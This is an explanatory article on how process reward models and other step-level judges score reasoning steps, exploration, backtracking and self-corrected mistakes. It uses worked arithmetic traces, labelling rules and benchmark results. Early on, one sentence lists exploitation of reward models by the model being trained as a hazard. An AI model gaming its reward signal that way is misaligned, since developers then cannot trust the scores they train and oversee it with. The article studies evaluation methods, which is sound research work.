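# How step-level judges score exploration, backtracking and recovered mistakes

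## What step-level judges do and what counts as a recovered mistake

A step-level judge is a model that scores each step of another model's work, whereas an ordinary grader scores only the final result. Developers use the scores to choose among answers, to guide a search for an answer, and to train the model that produced the steps. Language models now reason at length before answering, and they also work as agents, using software tools or text commands over many turns. In both kinds of work, they make mistakes and later correct some of them. A corrected mistake is awkward to score because the step was wrong but the result did not suffer, and the correcting step was needed only because of the mistake. Training on scores that treat such episodes as failures might teach a model to make fewer mistakes, but it might also teach the model not to correct the ones it makes.

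### Steps, judges and the uses of a score

A *step* is one unit of a model's output that a judge scores, either a passage of reasoning or one agent action with its result. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence from the task to the final answer or end state. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) points out that simple rules, such as splitting at every sentence or blank line, can produce steps of inconsistent size, and that some researchers prompt a language model to split the text instead. If the steps are coarse, a mistake and its correction can fall in the same step, and the judge can then give only one score for both.

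An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer or end state is right. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes a way to combine the two kinds of reward, describes outcome rewards as reliable and hard to cheat when the checker is trustworthy. They are also sparse, because one number for a whole trajectory doesn't show which steps helped.

A *process reward model* (PRM) gives each step its own score. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, the term usually means a language model with a small extra output layer, which developers train on labelled steps to predict a number. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes other PRMs that write a short critique first and derive the score from it. A developer can also prompt a general language model to act as judge without training it for the task. The developer may ask it to find the first wrong step in a complete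 solution, or to judge one step given the task and the steps before it. Both trained and prompted judges can make mistakes, and *VeriGate* lists bias, poor calibration and exploitation by the model being trained among the hazards of PRMs.

The simplest use of step-level judges is choosing among finished answers. The developer samples several answers to one problem, combines each answer's step scores into a single number and keeps the answer with the highest. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, multiply the step scores together. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies them for some PRMs and takes the lowest for others, while Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, use the score at the last step. The method strongly affects how recovered mistakes are scored. With a product or a minimum,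 one low step score keeps the combined score low whatever the model does afterwards, while the last step's score may not reflect the mistake at all.

In search, the judge scores unfinished solutions. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, samples several possible next steps from each, scores the results, and continues with the best few. A low score can end a line of reasoning before the model has had a chance to repair it.

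The remaining use of step scores is training. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn high reward more likely, and step scores can supply reward at every step, which is most useful on problems where the model seldom reaches a right final answer. Developers also use step scores to select examples for a smaller model to imitate. In both cases, the scores affect what a model later writes on other problems.

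### Why reasoning and agent runs look untidy

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that textbook solutions to hard problems leave out most of the work that produced them. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which a line turns around one point of a finite set until it meets another, which then becomes the pivot. The solution is a few sentences long and requires no advanced knowledge, but only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that did not work, such as convex hulls. Those who succeeded experimented with drawings and small cases, which the published proof leaves out along with the failed attempts.

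In a *long chain of thought*, the model writes out its reasoning as it tries approaches, checks itself and turns back before it answers. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, compared the thinking of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 with the neat answers that follow it. The thinking branched, returned to earlier steps and revised assumptions, and each passage fitted less well with the whole than in the answers. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) separates several of these moves for annotators. A step *deduces* if it works out the consequence of the previous one, *proposes* if it opens a new angle, *verifies* if it pauses to check without giving up the current path, and *backtracks* if it rejects that path and retreats. Of these moves, only deduction is common in a textbook solution.

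Agents have another reason to explore, since much of what they need to know is in an environment they have not yet examined. In *AgentProcessBench*, a collection of 1,000 agent trajectories with human labels on every agent step, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) note that agents often have to learn an environment's constraints by trial and error. An *exploratory step* is a reasonable step that the model takes to gain information or test an approach, whether or not it helps. Agents can also make mistakes that they cannot undo, such as sending an email, whereas a model that is only reasoning can go back and correct a bad equation.

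### One mistake and its repair

A small task is enough to show the difficulty. Find the remainder when the sum of the whole numbers up to 20 that are divisible by 3 or 5 is divided by 7. A model writes this, which will be trace A:

1. The multiples of 3 sum to 63 and the multiples of 5 sum to 50.
2. The total is 113.
3. Dividing 113 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.
4. 15 is in both lists, so the total is 98.
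5. Dividing 98 by 7 leaves a remainder of 0.

Step 2 is the mistake, because it counts 15 twice. Step 3 builds on the mistake. Step 4 is the *repair step*, which identifies the error and corrects it in a single sentence. Some training schemes use two steps for this, as in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), where one step signals that the previous step was wrong and another replaces the wrong step. Step 5 gives the right answer.

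Two other traces serve as comparisons. Trace B has the same first three steps, then stops with the answer 1. Trace C makes no mistakes and finds the sums 63 and 50, subtracts the shared 15 to get 98, and answers 0.

The error in trace A is a *recovered mistake*, a wrong step whose effect the model later removes so that it doesn't affect the result. In trace B the same error is unrecovered. A correct final answer doesn't prove a recovery, because a model can reach it through bad reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier cite findings from ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in mathematical solutions, where the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning reached 51.8% on one set of olympiad problems. Noticing a mistake doesn't prove a recovery either. An agent that deletes the wrong file and then reports the error has made an honest correction, but the mistake counts as recovered only if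 the file is restored.

### Three questions behind one score

A judge that returns 0.3 for a step may be answering any of several questions, and researchers have not always kept them apart. One is whether the step is correct. Another is whether it raises the chance of success. A developer who is training the model also needs to know whether the model should do the same thing again in the same situation. For the middle of trace A the answers come apart:

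| Step | Is it correct? | Does it raise the chance of success? | Should the model do it again in this situation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. The total is 113 | No | No, though the harm depends on how often the model catches such errors | No; it could have subtracted 15 at once |
| 3. The remainder is 1 | The division is right, the number divided is wrong | Hardly, unless the odd result prompts a check | No; checking the total would be better |
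| 4. The total is 98 | Yes | Yes, by a lot | Yes, if the total has counted 15 twice |

Step 3 is hard to label as correct or incorrect because it is valid on its own but rests on a wrong premise. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call this an "accumulation error" and distinguish it from a "native error", a fault in the step itself. Whoever labels the training data must decide whether a judge should mark both as wrong. Under the first-error rule, a common choice, they avoid this decision because labelling stops at the first wrong step, which here is step 2.

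The chance of success is a matter of prediction. Zhang and colleagues draw the line this way: a PRM in the strict sense checks whether the current step is right, while a *value model* estimates the prospect of reaching the right answer from there. That prospect depends on who does the rest of the work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a careless model solves the task 80 times in 100 after step 1 but only 30 times in 100 after step 2. The mistake costs it 50 points. A careful model that nearly always rereads its lists might go from 95 to 94. The false total is equally false in both cases, and yet a judge of prospects would punish it heavily in one and ignore it in the other. (Rollout labels, which estimate a step's quality by having a model continue from it many times, have this property built in.)

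Setlur and colleagues add a distinction within this question. A high chance of success *after* a step may only mean that the position was already good. They define the progress of a step as the difference:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

In one of their examples, a search that ranks positions only by chance of success keeps a step that lowered the chance by 0.05 and drops another that raised it by 0.20, because the harmful step started from a better position. On the progress measure, step 4 of trace A may well score higher than any step of trace C, because the repair recovers a large loss that trace C never had. Trace C is still the better work.

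This is why the question of whether the model should repeat a step has to include "in this situation". We don't want a model to count 15 twice so that it can correct itself, but once it has done so, it should write step 4. The questions also have different answers when an agent is exploring. Suppose an agent looking for a mug opens a cabinet and finds it empty. Correctness hardly applies, and the agent's chance of success may have fallen because it has one fewer place to look and one fewer action left. Opening the cabinet was still sensible given what the agent had observed, and it should do the same next time, so a score based on how the step turned out would penalize a good decision.

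Setlur and colleagues dispute the common view that step rewards should mainly measure correctness. They argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer. In their experiments, reinforcement learning that rewarded progress as well as the outcome gained more than 6% in accuracy over outcome reward models. This is good evidence for rewarding progress, but weaker evidence that the incorrect steps were useful, since the gain could come from better credit for the correct ones.

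### How much of the trajectory the judge receives

The same judge, asked the same question, can also score a step differently depending on what text it is given. If it sees each step without context, step 3 of trace A passes, since 113 divided by 7 does leave 1, and step 2 contains nothing to object to. The repair is the step most likely to look suspect, because it refers to two lists that the judge does not have. Mukherjee and colleagues judge steps in isolation only for calculation errors, and check a step's logic against the earlier steps it depends on. Giving the judge only those steps, instead of everything that came before, improved error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points, so more context is not automatically better.

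Most PRMs receive the task and all steps up to the one they score. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) observes that this matches their use in generation and search, where the later steps do not exist yet. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agents, likewise gives a prompted judge only what the agent had at that moment. Traces A and B are identical through step 3, so a judge of this kind receives the same input for those steps and has no basis for scoring them differently. It cannot take the later repair into account when scoring step 2. It can credit the repair only at the step where it occurs, and some procedures stop before reaching it. One of the methods in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) gives a judge the log of a failed run step by step and stops at the first step the judge flags.

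A judge that sees the whole trajectory can read in step 4 an explicit statement of what was wrong with step 2, and can see that the error did no lasting harm. The extra text can therefore make a judge stricter when it scores correctness and more forgiving when it scores usefulness.

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing the full trajectory changes a judge's scores in ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents control with text commands. In one task, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It made a mistake and recovered from it, putting the mug in cold, then taking it out, heating it and putting it back. The researchers asked a model called JEV whether each action had helped achieve the goal. With only the preceding steps, JEV gave the premature placement 0.79, taking the mug back 0.22 and opening the microwave 0.20, so it scored the mistake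 well above the repair. With the full trajectory, the placement fell to 0.60, taking the mug back rose to 0.50 and opening the microwave rose to 0.76. The scores clearly improved, although the mistake still outscored the action that undid it. This is a single example, but across 167 trajectories, seeing the full trajectory moved actions by an average of 3.3 places in JEV's rankings.

Showing a judge the whole trajectory helped only when the question was suitable. When Liu and colleagues showed JEV full trajectories and asked whether the task would succeed after each action, it scored actions that completed a subgoal just 0.05 above actions that changed nothing. All actions in a trajectory share one outcome, so they got similar scores. Asking instead whether the action had helped widened the gap to 0.36. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which also varied the view and the instruction separately,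 got a different result. Its judge needed to see the steps to catch any fault that left the agent's final reply unchanged, while the instruction mattered for only two kinds of fault, wrong tools and invented arguments. The tasks differ in that spotting a planted fault is easier to specify than ranking how much each action contributed.

The choice of question also affected training. Liu and colleagues added JEV's full-view scores to the outcome reward of a small model. The model completed 82.9% of its ALFWorld tasks when the question was whether each action had helped, but only 69.3% when the question was whether the task would succeed. The second result was below the 72.8% that earlier work had reported for outcome rewards alone.

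## How labelling rules treat the steps after an error

A process reward model learns from labelled steps, so its score for a repair depends heavily on how its labelling rule treats the steps after a mistake. The table applies six rules to trace A from the previous section, in which the model counts 15 twice at step 2 and corrects the total at step 4.

| Labelling rule | 1. Sums are 63 and 50 | 2. Total is 113 | 3. Remainder is 1 | 4. Total is 98 | 5. Remainder is 0 |
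|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-error rule, labelling stops at the error | right | wrong | no label | no label | no label |
| First-error rule, everything after the error is wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Rollout label, right if one continuation in eight succeeds | right | almost always right | almost always right | right | right |
| Rollout label, ignoring continuations that correct the step | right | wrong | unclear | right | right |
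| Error propagation and error cessation | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Standing derivation, judged after each step | sound | flawed | flawed | sound | sound |

The rollout rows assume the careless model from the earlier illustration, which still solves the task 30 times in 100 after making the mistake. The labels in the last row describe the reasoning the model still relies on, not the step itself.

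### The first-error rule

Under the *first-error rule*, labellers look only for the earliest wrong step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used this rule at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) to build PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 mathematical solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label covered valid but unhelpful steps, such as a poor suggestion, so an unproductive attempt did not have to count as an error. In the main phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, the task ended at the first negative step. In a smaller early phase, labellers rated several candidates for each next step, and the solution then continued from a positive or neutral one. In both phases, labellers rated a step only if they had accepted all the steps before it.

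Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake for practical reasons. They wanted a fair comparison between a PRM and a reward model trained only on final answers. Both kinds of training indicate that every step of a correct solution is right, but for an incorrect solution the step labels also give the location of the first mistake. Labels beyond that point would have widened the PRM's advantage and cost more to collect. They also argued that, without an answer to check against, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. This is true of solutions that never repair anything, but trace A contains a mistake and still reaches a sound conclusion.

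Labellers would rarely have seen traces like A anyway. To get the most from each label, the researchers mainly picked solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 13.2% of the solutions in the main phase reached the correct answer.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a conceptual reason for the same rule in *ProcessBench*. They describe the correctness of a step like step 3 of trace A, which reasons validly from a false value, as "ambiguous or debatable". Judges on their benchmark therefore only have to locate the earliest error or report that there is none. At least three experts agreed on the label for each of its 3,400 solutions. The correct answer for trace A is step 2. A judge could rate the repair 0 or 1 without changing its result, so a high score on ProcessBench is not evidence that a judge handles repairs well.

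Neither choice did much harm when solutions were short. The solutions in ProcessBench average between 5.1 and 8.9 steps, depending on the difficulty of the problems, and many of the errors come in the first few steps. Yang and colleagues, who proposed a different rule, accept that a model that doesn't habitually check its work will probably get everything wrong after its first mistake. The model in their study, however, wrote longer solutions, averaging 13.1 steps on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 25.8 steps on the harder AIME 2024 contest. Its AIME solutions contained an average of twelve words that signal reflection, such as "rethink" or "reconsider". If such a solution goes wrong at step 5, the first-error rule discards about twenty steps, including any that repair the error.

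Some researchers also label the steps after the first error. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes baseline PRMs whose training labels mark every step before the first significant error as correct and the later ones as incorrect. It defines a significant error as a step whose reasoning is wrong, or one that the model must revise to reach the right solution. Although this definition allows for revision, step 4 of trace A, which revises step 2, still counts as incorrect under this labelling rule.

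Neither version of the rule gives a judge an example of a step labelled correct after a wrong one, but the two affect it differently. A judge trained on PRM800K has seen no steps after a mistake, so its score for a repair is extrapolation and could be high or low. A judge trained on the filled-in labels learns that every step after an error is wrong, which is worse for long reasoning. The filled-in version can be defended by applying each label to the solution so far instead of to the newest step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* does this explicitly, calling an unfinished solution wrong if it contains an error anywhere, so no continuation can make it right. By that definition "wrong" is a true label at step 4, but it doesn't indicate whether step 4 itself is correct.

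### Rollout labels

A *rollout label* needs no human labeller, because it depends only on how many of a model's continuations from the step reach the known answer. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used eight continuations per step, written by a 7-billion-parameter model called Llemma, and labelled about 440,000 solutions in this way. There are two ways to turn the continuations into a label:

soft label = number of successful continuations ÷ number of continuations

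hard label = 1 if at least one continuation succeeds, otherwise 0

*Math-Shepherd* trained its PRM on hard labels, accurately named "has potential" and "no potential", but later researchers often treat them as verdicts on correctness. The difference is large when a model corrects itself. For the careless model at step 2, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, so the false total will almost always be labelled "has potential". The mistake then goes unpenalised, whereas the first-error rule would penalise it and give no credit for the repair.

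Soft labels help only with some models. They would show the careless model's large drop at step 2, but eight continuations are too few to detect the careful model's drop of one percentage point.

Correct steps can also fail the test. If a problem is so hard that the model solves it only one time in ten, even when every step so far is correct, all eight continuations will fail about 43% of the time, and the correct step will be labelled "wrong". Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) give examples of how a PRM trained on such data scores steps in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. The PRM gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as a prime number, although it is 13 × 37, and 86.7 to the next step, which relied on that error. In another solution, it gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of a number from base 3.

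Xie and colleagues also compared hard rollout labels with the human labels in PRM800K and found that they agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Labels based on continuations by a general 32-billion-parameter model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.549. This was lower than the 0.698 for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. One possible reason is that stronger models more often reach the right answer after a wrong step, although the small model also had the advantage of specialised training.

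Yang and colleagues tested how much the labels depend on the model that continues the solution. They had two models, one built on Qwen2.5 and the other on Llama 3.1, produce hard labels for every step in 1,000 solutions. The labels matched on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as the solutions got longer. If the labels are meant to judge correctness rather than estimate each model's own chance of reaching the right answer, at least one model was wrong about each of the remaining 21% of steps. The decline with length is a concern for labelling long reasoning, but longer solutions also tend to belong to harder problems, and difficulty may account for part of it.

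Rollouts also take a lot of compute, because every continuation of a long solution is long. Yang and colleagues used about 23,040 GPU hours to label nearly a million steps with rollouts.

### Error propagation and error cessation

Yang and colleagues replace the single cut-off with two rules for the steps after a mistake. Under *error propagation*, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or starting a new approach. Under *error cessation*, a step is right if it corrects the earlier error or starts a new approach that is free of errors. In trace A, step 3 is wrong under propagation and step 4 is right under cessation. Allowing for new approaches is important for backtracking because a model often abandons a failing line of reasoning without finding out what was wrong with it.

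These rules require an annotator that can follow a long argument. Yang and colleagues used o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. They gave it the problem, the whole solution and the correct answer, and asked it for a score of 0 or 1 and a short reason for each step. They then trained a PRM with 7 billion parameters on the resulting 1.7 million samples. Because o1 had the whole solution, it had access to any later repair when it labelled a mistake, whereas the PRM has to predict the same label from the steps up to that point.

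People with university degrees then checked the annotations. They accepted 96.3% of o1's verdicts, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o, two general models of the time. The checkers read the model's reason beside each verdict and did not label the steps independently, which probably raised all three figures. The gap between o1 and the others is too wide for that to explain, which suggests that the rules are hard to apply without a strong reasoning model.

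One published annotation applies the rules to an eleven-step solution. The problem gives the distances and times of five runners and asks who had the second highest average speed. At step 5, the model divides Briana's distance of 4 by her time of 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. Step 6 ranks the runners using the wrong speed and puts Carla second. Step 7 raises the possibility that the data was misunderstood, then compares the same numbers again. Step 8 rechecks every division, but divides Briana's time by her distance and declares the calculations correct. Step 9 corrects her speed to 1.6 and puts her second. The annotator gave 1 to steps 1 to 4, 0 to steps 5 to 8, and 1 to steps 9 to 11. The first-error rule would leave the last six steps unlabelled, including the correction at step 9.

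Steps 7 and 8 are both attempts to check the work. Step 8 contains an error of its own and would be wrong under any rule about correctness. Step 7 is wrong only because it repeats a ranking based on the earlier mistake. Pausing there was sensible, and a model that never paused would not have reached step 9. The propagation rule credits a check that finds the mistake but marks a reasonable check that misses it as an error, at least while a mistake is outstanding.

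The prompt also contains a rule for the last step, which gets 1 if its answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. This rule can conflict with propagation when an uncorrected mistake happens not to change the answer, because the last step then builds on an error but still matches the known answer. Yang and colleagues use the last step's score to choose among finished answers, so a solution that reached the right answer by luck could score well.

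Yang and colleagues trained one PRM on rollout labels and another on o1's labels for the same solutions, with about a million steps each. Each PRM then chose among 64 answers to every MATH500 problem. The PRM trained on rollout labels chose correctly for 76.0% of problems, and the one trained on o1's labels did so for 78.6%. With answers from the Llama-based model, the figures were 43.6% and 51.8%. The better labelling rule may not explain all of the improvement, because the o1 labels also came from a much stronger model that was given the correct answer.

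A second experiment is better evidence about the rule because it kept o1 as the annotator and changed only the cut-off. Yang and colleagues trained a PRM on the same solutions but dropped every label after the first error. On MATH500, again with 64 answers to choose from, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 78.0%. When they added more solutions, also cut off at the first error, to restore the original number of labels, accuracy returned to 79.2%. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the PRM with full labels chose correctly on seven (23.3%), against six (20.0%) with the cut-off and five (16.7%) with the cut-off and extra solutions. Most of the measured benefit may therefore come from getting more labels out of each solution. The experiment provides little evidence that labels on repairs teach a PRM something that ordinary labels cannot, though choosing among finished answers is an insensitive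 test of that.

### Reading the later reasoning to correct a label

Xie and colleagues keep rollout labels but try to remove the successes that came from a repair. For each continuation that reaches the right answer, they give a prompted judge the problem, the earlier steps, the step in question and the continuation. They ask the judge to decide whether the step itself is correct and to look for later corrections of a flaw that began there. If the judge finds such a correction, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. The hard label is then computed as usual from the remaining successes.

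A continuation from step 2 of trace A can reach the answer 0 only by undoing the double count, barring a lucky second mistake. The judge should reject all continuations that succeed this way, which changes the step's label from right to wrong. Step 4 keeps its label because it contains nothing for the continuations to correct. The method therefore labels the mistake wrong and the repair right, as Yang and colleagues' rules do.

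Step 3 is harder to judge, and two reasonable judges could disagree about it. Its flaw began in step 2, and under the prompt's rules, corrections unrelated to a flaw in the current step should not count against that step. However, inconsistency with the original problem is also a flaw under those rules, and a remainder computed from 113 is inconsistent with the problem.

The correction improved the labels but left many of them wrong. When one copy of a general 7-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations and another judged them, agreement with the human labels rose from 61.0% to 68.2%, and F1 rose from 0.521 to 0.685. Some labels stayed wrong because the procedure can only remove successes, so it cannot correct the label of a right step whose continuations all failed.

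Xie and colleagues deal with those cases during training. They train a PRM on the corrected labels, use it to score every training step, replace the labels that differ strongly from its scores, and train again. This works only if the PRM is right more often than the label when the two differ strongly. They assume this is true once the correction has removed much of the noise. Average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 for a PRM trained on plain rollout labels, 44.3 after the correction and 57.4 after the repeated relabelling.

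These large gains in finding mistakes don't show how well the PRM judges repairs, because both benchmarks follow the first-error rule. PRM800K has no human labels for right steps after a wrong one, and ProcessBench does not score anything after the earliest error. Xie and colleagues also did not use their PRM for reinforcement learning, so its effect on a model in training is unknown.

### Judging only what still stands

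An appendix to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes judging the derivation that remains after the model retracts something. It represents reasoning as a graph in which each node is a premise or a conclusion and each arrow leads from a statement to one derived from it. Ordinary steps add nodes. If a node is false or does not follow from the nodes it depends on, the graph contains an error, and adding nodes cannot remove that error. A step that backtracks can also delete nodes. In trace A, step 4 deletes the total of 113 and the remainder of 1 that depended on it, which makes the graph sound again.

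After every step, someone would write out the current graph as a plain solution, as if the model had never gone back, and a judge would estimate the chance that this solution contains an error. A step counts as improving the reasoning if the estimate falls, harming it if the estimate rises, and neutral if the estimate stays about the same.

This rule differs from error propagation in how it labels steps while a mistake remains uncorrected. Step 3 of trace A leaves a flawed derivation flawed, so it is labelled neutral rather than wrong, as is the failed check at step 7 of the runners problem. A sound approach that the model tries and drops would also be neutral, since the derivation had no error before or after it. This is the most lenient of the rules towards exploration and doubt. It is also practical, because the judge would need no labelled examples of repairs. Every text it received would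 look like an ordinary solution without backtracking.

The proposal is a conceptual extension that the paper does not test. The appendix says only that the method "could in principle be applied" in this way. The main text covers only reasoning without self-correction. Its experiments involve locating errors in ProcessBench and a multi-subject dataset, and choosing among answers on MATH500. None of them converts a self-correcting solution into successive graphs.

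Deciding what each step retracts is the untested part and also the difficult one, because models rarely state it explicitly. Step 4 of trace A never mentions the remainder of 1, so a reader has to infer that the step retracts it along with the 113. Step 7 of the runners problem opens with "Wait a minute" but retracts nothing. A converter that treated every such phrase as a retraction would count errors as retracted when the model still relies on them, and one that required an explicit retraction would miss many real repairs.

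A related idea does have experiments behind it. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained a PRM that tracks whether the current derivation contains an unresolved error. For each step it estimates two probabilities. The *break* probability is the chance that the step spoils a sound derivation, and the *repair* probability is the chance that it makes a flawed one sound. If pₜ is the probability that the derivation is sound after step t, then

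pₜ = pₜ₋₁ × (1 − breakₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁) × repairₜ

Invented numbers for trace A show how the score moves. Suppose the derivation is certainly sound after step 1, and step 2 has a break probability of 0.9, which lowers the score to 0.10. Step 3 is unlikely to repair the error (break 0.1, repair 0.05), and the score is about 0.14. Step 4 has a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0.05, which raises the score to 0.91. If every repair probability is zero, the formula becomes the first-error rule expressed in probabilities, so the score can never rise and is about 0.09 after step 4.

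Gan and colleagues took their step labels from PRM800K, which contains no right step after a wrong one. To teach the PRM about repairs, they added three solutions with only a final-answer label for every solution with step labels. When the PRM rates a solution as flawed halfway through but the final answer is right, training raises the repair probabilities of the later steps. A right answer reached by luck would have the same effect, so Gan and colleagues used filtered data to make such cases rarer.

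To test whether the PRM had learned to recognise repairs, another language model labelled about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps. The PRM generally gave higher repair scores to steps that corrected an error than to steps that left one in place. Allowing for repairs also improved accuracy in two tests. In beam search, the full PRM reached 72.2%, against 68.9% for a version trained with the repair probability fixed at zero. In reinforcement learning, a model trained with the full PRM's scores reached 65.4%, against 63.2% with the other version's scores.

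It is less clear that the PRM tracks a particular error from the step where it occurs to the step where the model corrects it. Gan and colleagues measured how much the score after a step depends on whether the derivation was sound before it. For the median step, the score differed by only 0.09 between a certainly sound and a certainly flawed starting point. The trained PRM comes close to scoring the whole text afresh at each step, and a PRM that does this can detect that a solution is back on track without having detected the earlier error.

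## How judges score self-correction in long chains of thought

Most PRMs available in early 2025 were trained on short solutions that seldom contained a labelled repair. Yang and colleagues tested how three of them handled longer reasoning with self-correction. They assembled two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. One set had no errors in any step, and each solution in the other contained a mistake that the model later repaired, as in trace A. They had each PRM classify every solution as correct or incorrect.

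| PRM | Accuracy on error-free solutions | Accuracy on repaired solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Every final answer was right, so a PRM lost accuracy only by rejecting right answers. The Qwen PRM rejected 2% of the error-free solutions and 12% of those in which the model had corrected its own mistakes. Math-Shepherd-7B rejected 21% and 73%.

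### What the gap measures

Yang and colleagues do not say how they turned a PRM's step scores into a verdict on a whole solution, and the meaning of the gap depends on the method. If they used the lowest step score, a PRM would reject trace A because it gave a low score to step 2, which is wrong, and the fault would lie in the method of combining scores. If they used the last step's score, a PRM that rejected trace A would have made a clear error, because it would have given a low score to the correct statement that 98 divided by 7 leaves no remainder.

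Yang and colleagues also do not report the size of the two sets or any attempt to match them. The mistake and its repair add length to a solution, and a solution that contains them probably comes from a harder problem. In their data, solutions to grade-school problems averaged 2,339 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), against 12,908 for AIME problems. A PRM that does worse on long solutions to hard problems would therefore show a gap too. Length and difficulty might explain the Qwen PRM's 10 points, but are less likely to explain Math-Shepherd-7B's 52. A cleaner test would cut the mistake and its repair out of each solution and have the PRM score both versions.

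The test also has no solutions with wrong answers, such as trace B. A judge that approved everything would score 1.00 on both sets, so a small gap does not prove that a PRM can recognise a repair.

### Whether a mistake should lower the score

A judge has some reason to be wary after a mistake, because models often fail to correct it. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions to each of 60 AIME questions from two reasoning models. They dropped the questions that a model always or never solved, then had that model answer using only the first stretch of its reasoning. For one of the models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when this early answer was wrong. The drop was 43% on the hardest questions and 33% on the easiest, so difficulty does not explain the whole drop.

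They also planted errors by taking the conclusion of a correct solution, removing the sentences that stated the answer, changing the answer by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared, and starting a new solution with the altered text. The DeepSeek model then reached the right answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 94.8% when the text was unaltered. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%.

PRM scores for early reasoning can be useful for the same reason. Liao and colleagues sampled 64 openings of 512 tokens each, scored them with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and continued only the highest-scoring ones. A majority vote among the continued solutions was as accurate as a vote among all 64 and used up to 70% less computation. The same PRM rejected 12% of the repaired solutions in Yang and colleagues' test.

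But predicting trouble is reasonable only while the outcome is unknown. At step 2 of trace A, a low score is right whether the judge is scoring correctness or the chance of success. By step 5, the model has already fixed the mistake, and the judge's input includes the fix.

### Errors in both directions

Yang and colleagues also tested PRMs on single steps, using 800 solutions to MATH500 and AIME 2024 problems. The labels came from o1 and human annotators. In the table, precision is the share of PRM-approved steps that were correct, and recall is the share of correct steps that the PRM approved.

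| PRM | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRM800K | 0.640 | 0.963 |
| Trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data | 0.613 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.863 | 0.376 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.936 | 0.351 |
| Yang and colleagues' PRM | 0.850 | 0.806 |

Math-Shepherd-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B are too strict, since they rejected more than 60% of the right steps. The Qwen PRM and the two PRMs trained on public datasets are too lenient, since more than a third of the steps they approved were wrong. These three may do little better than a judge that approves every step. The figures imply that at most about 61% of the steps were right. At 61%, approving every step would give an F1 of 0.76, compared with the Qwen PRM's 0.768.

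The Qwen PRM's small gap on the repaired solutions may therefore owe more to leniency than to skill at recognising repairs. Skywork-PRM-7B approves only 35% of right steps, so it could hardly accept 93% of error-free solutions if it had to approve every step in them. The missing decision rule more likely used the last step, which Yang and colleagues use to choose among answers, or an average. This inference would fail if the error-free solutions were much easier than the 800 in the step-level test. If the rule did use the last step, the PRMs really were failing to credit right steps after a repair.

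A PRM's strictness depends on more than its training labels. Math-Shepherd-7B and the PRM that Yang and colleagues trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data learned from essentially the same labels, yet one rejected most correct steps and the other almost none. The difference must come from the underlying language model, the training procedure or the score required to approve a step.

Yang and colleagues' PRM had the best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.828, but the test was biased towards it because it was trained on o1's labels under error propagation and error cessation, and o1 also helped to label the test. A PRM that scores a valid deduction from a false value as correct, like step 3 of trace A, loses precision if the test labels count that step as wrong. The results pool all steps, so they do not show how any of the PRMs scored repair steps.

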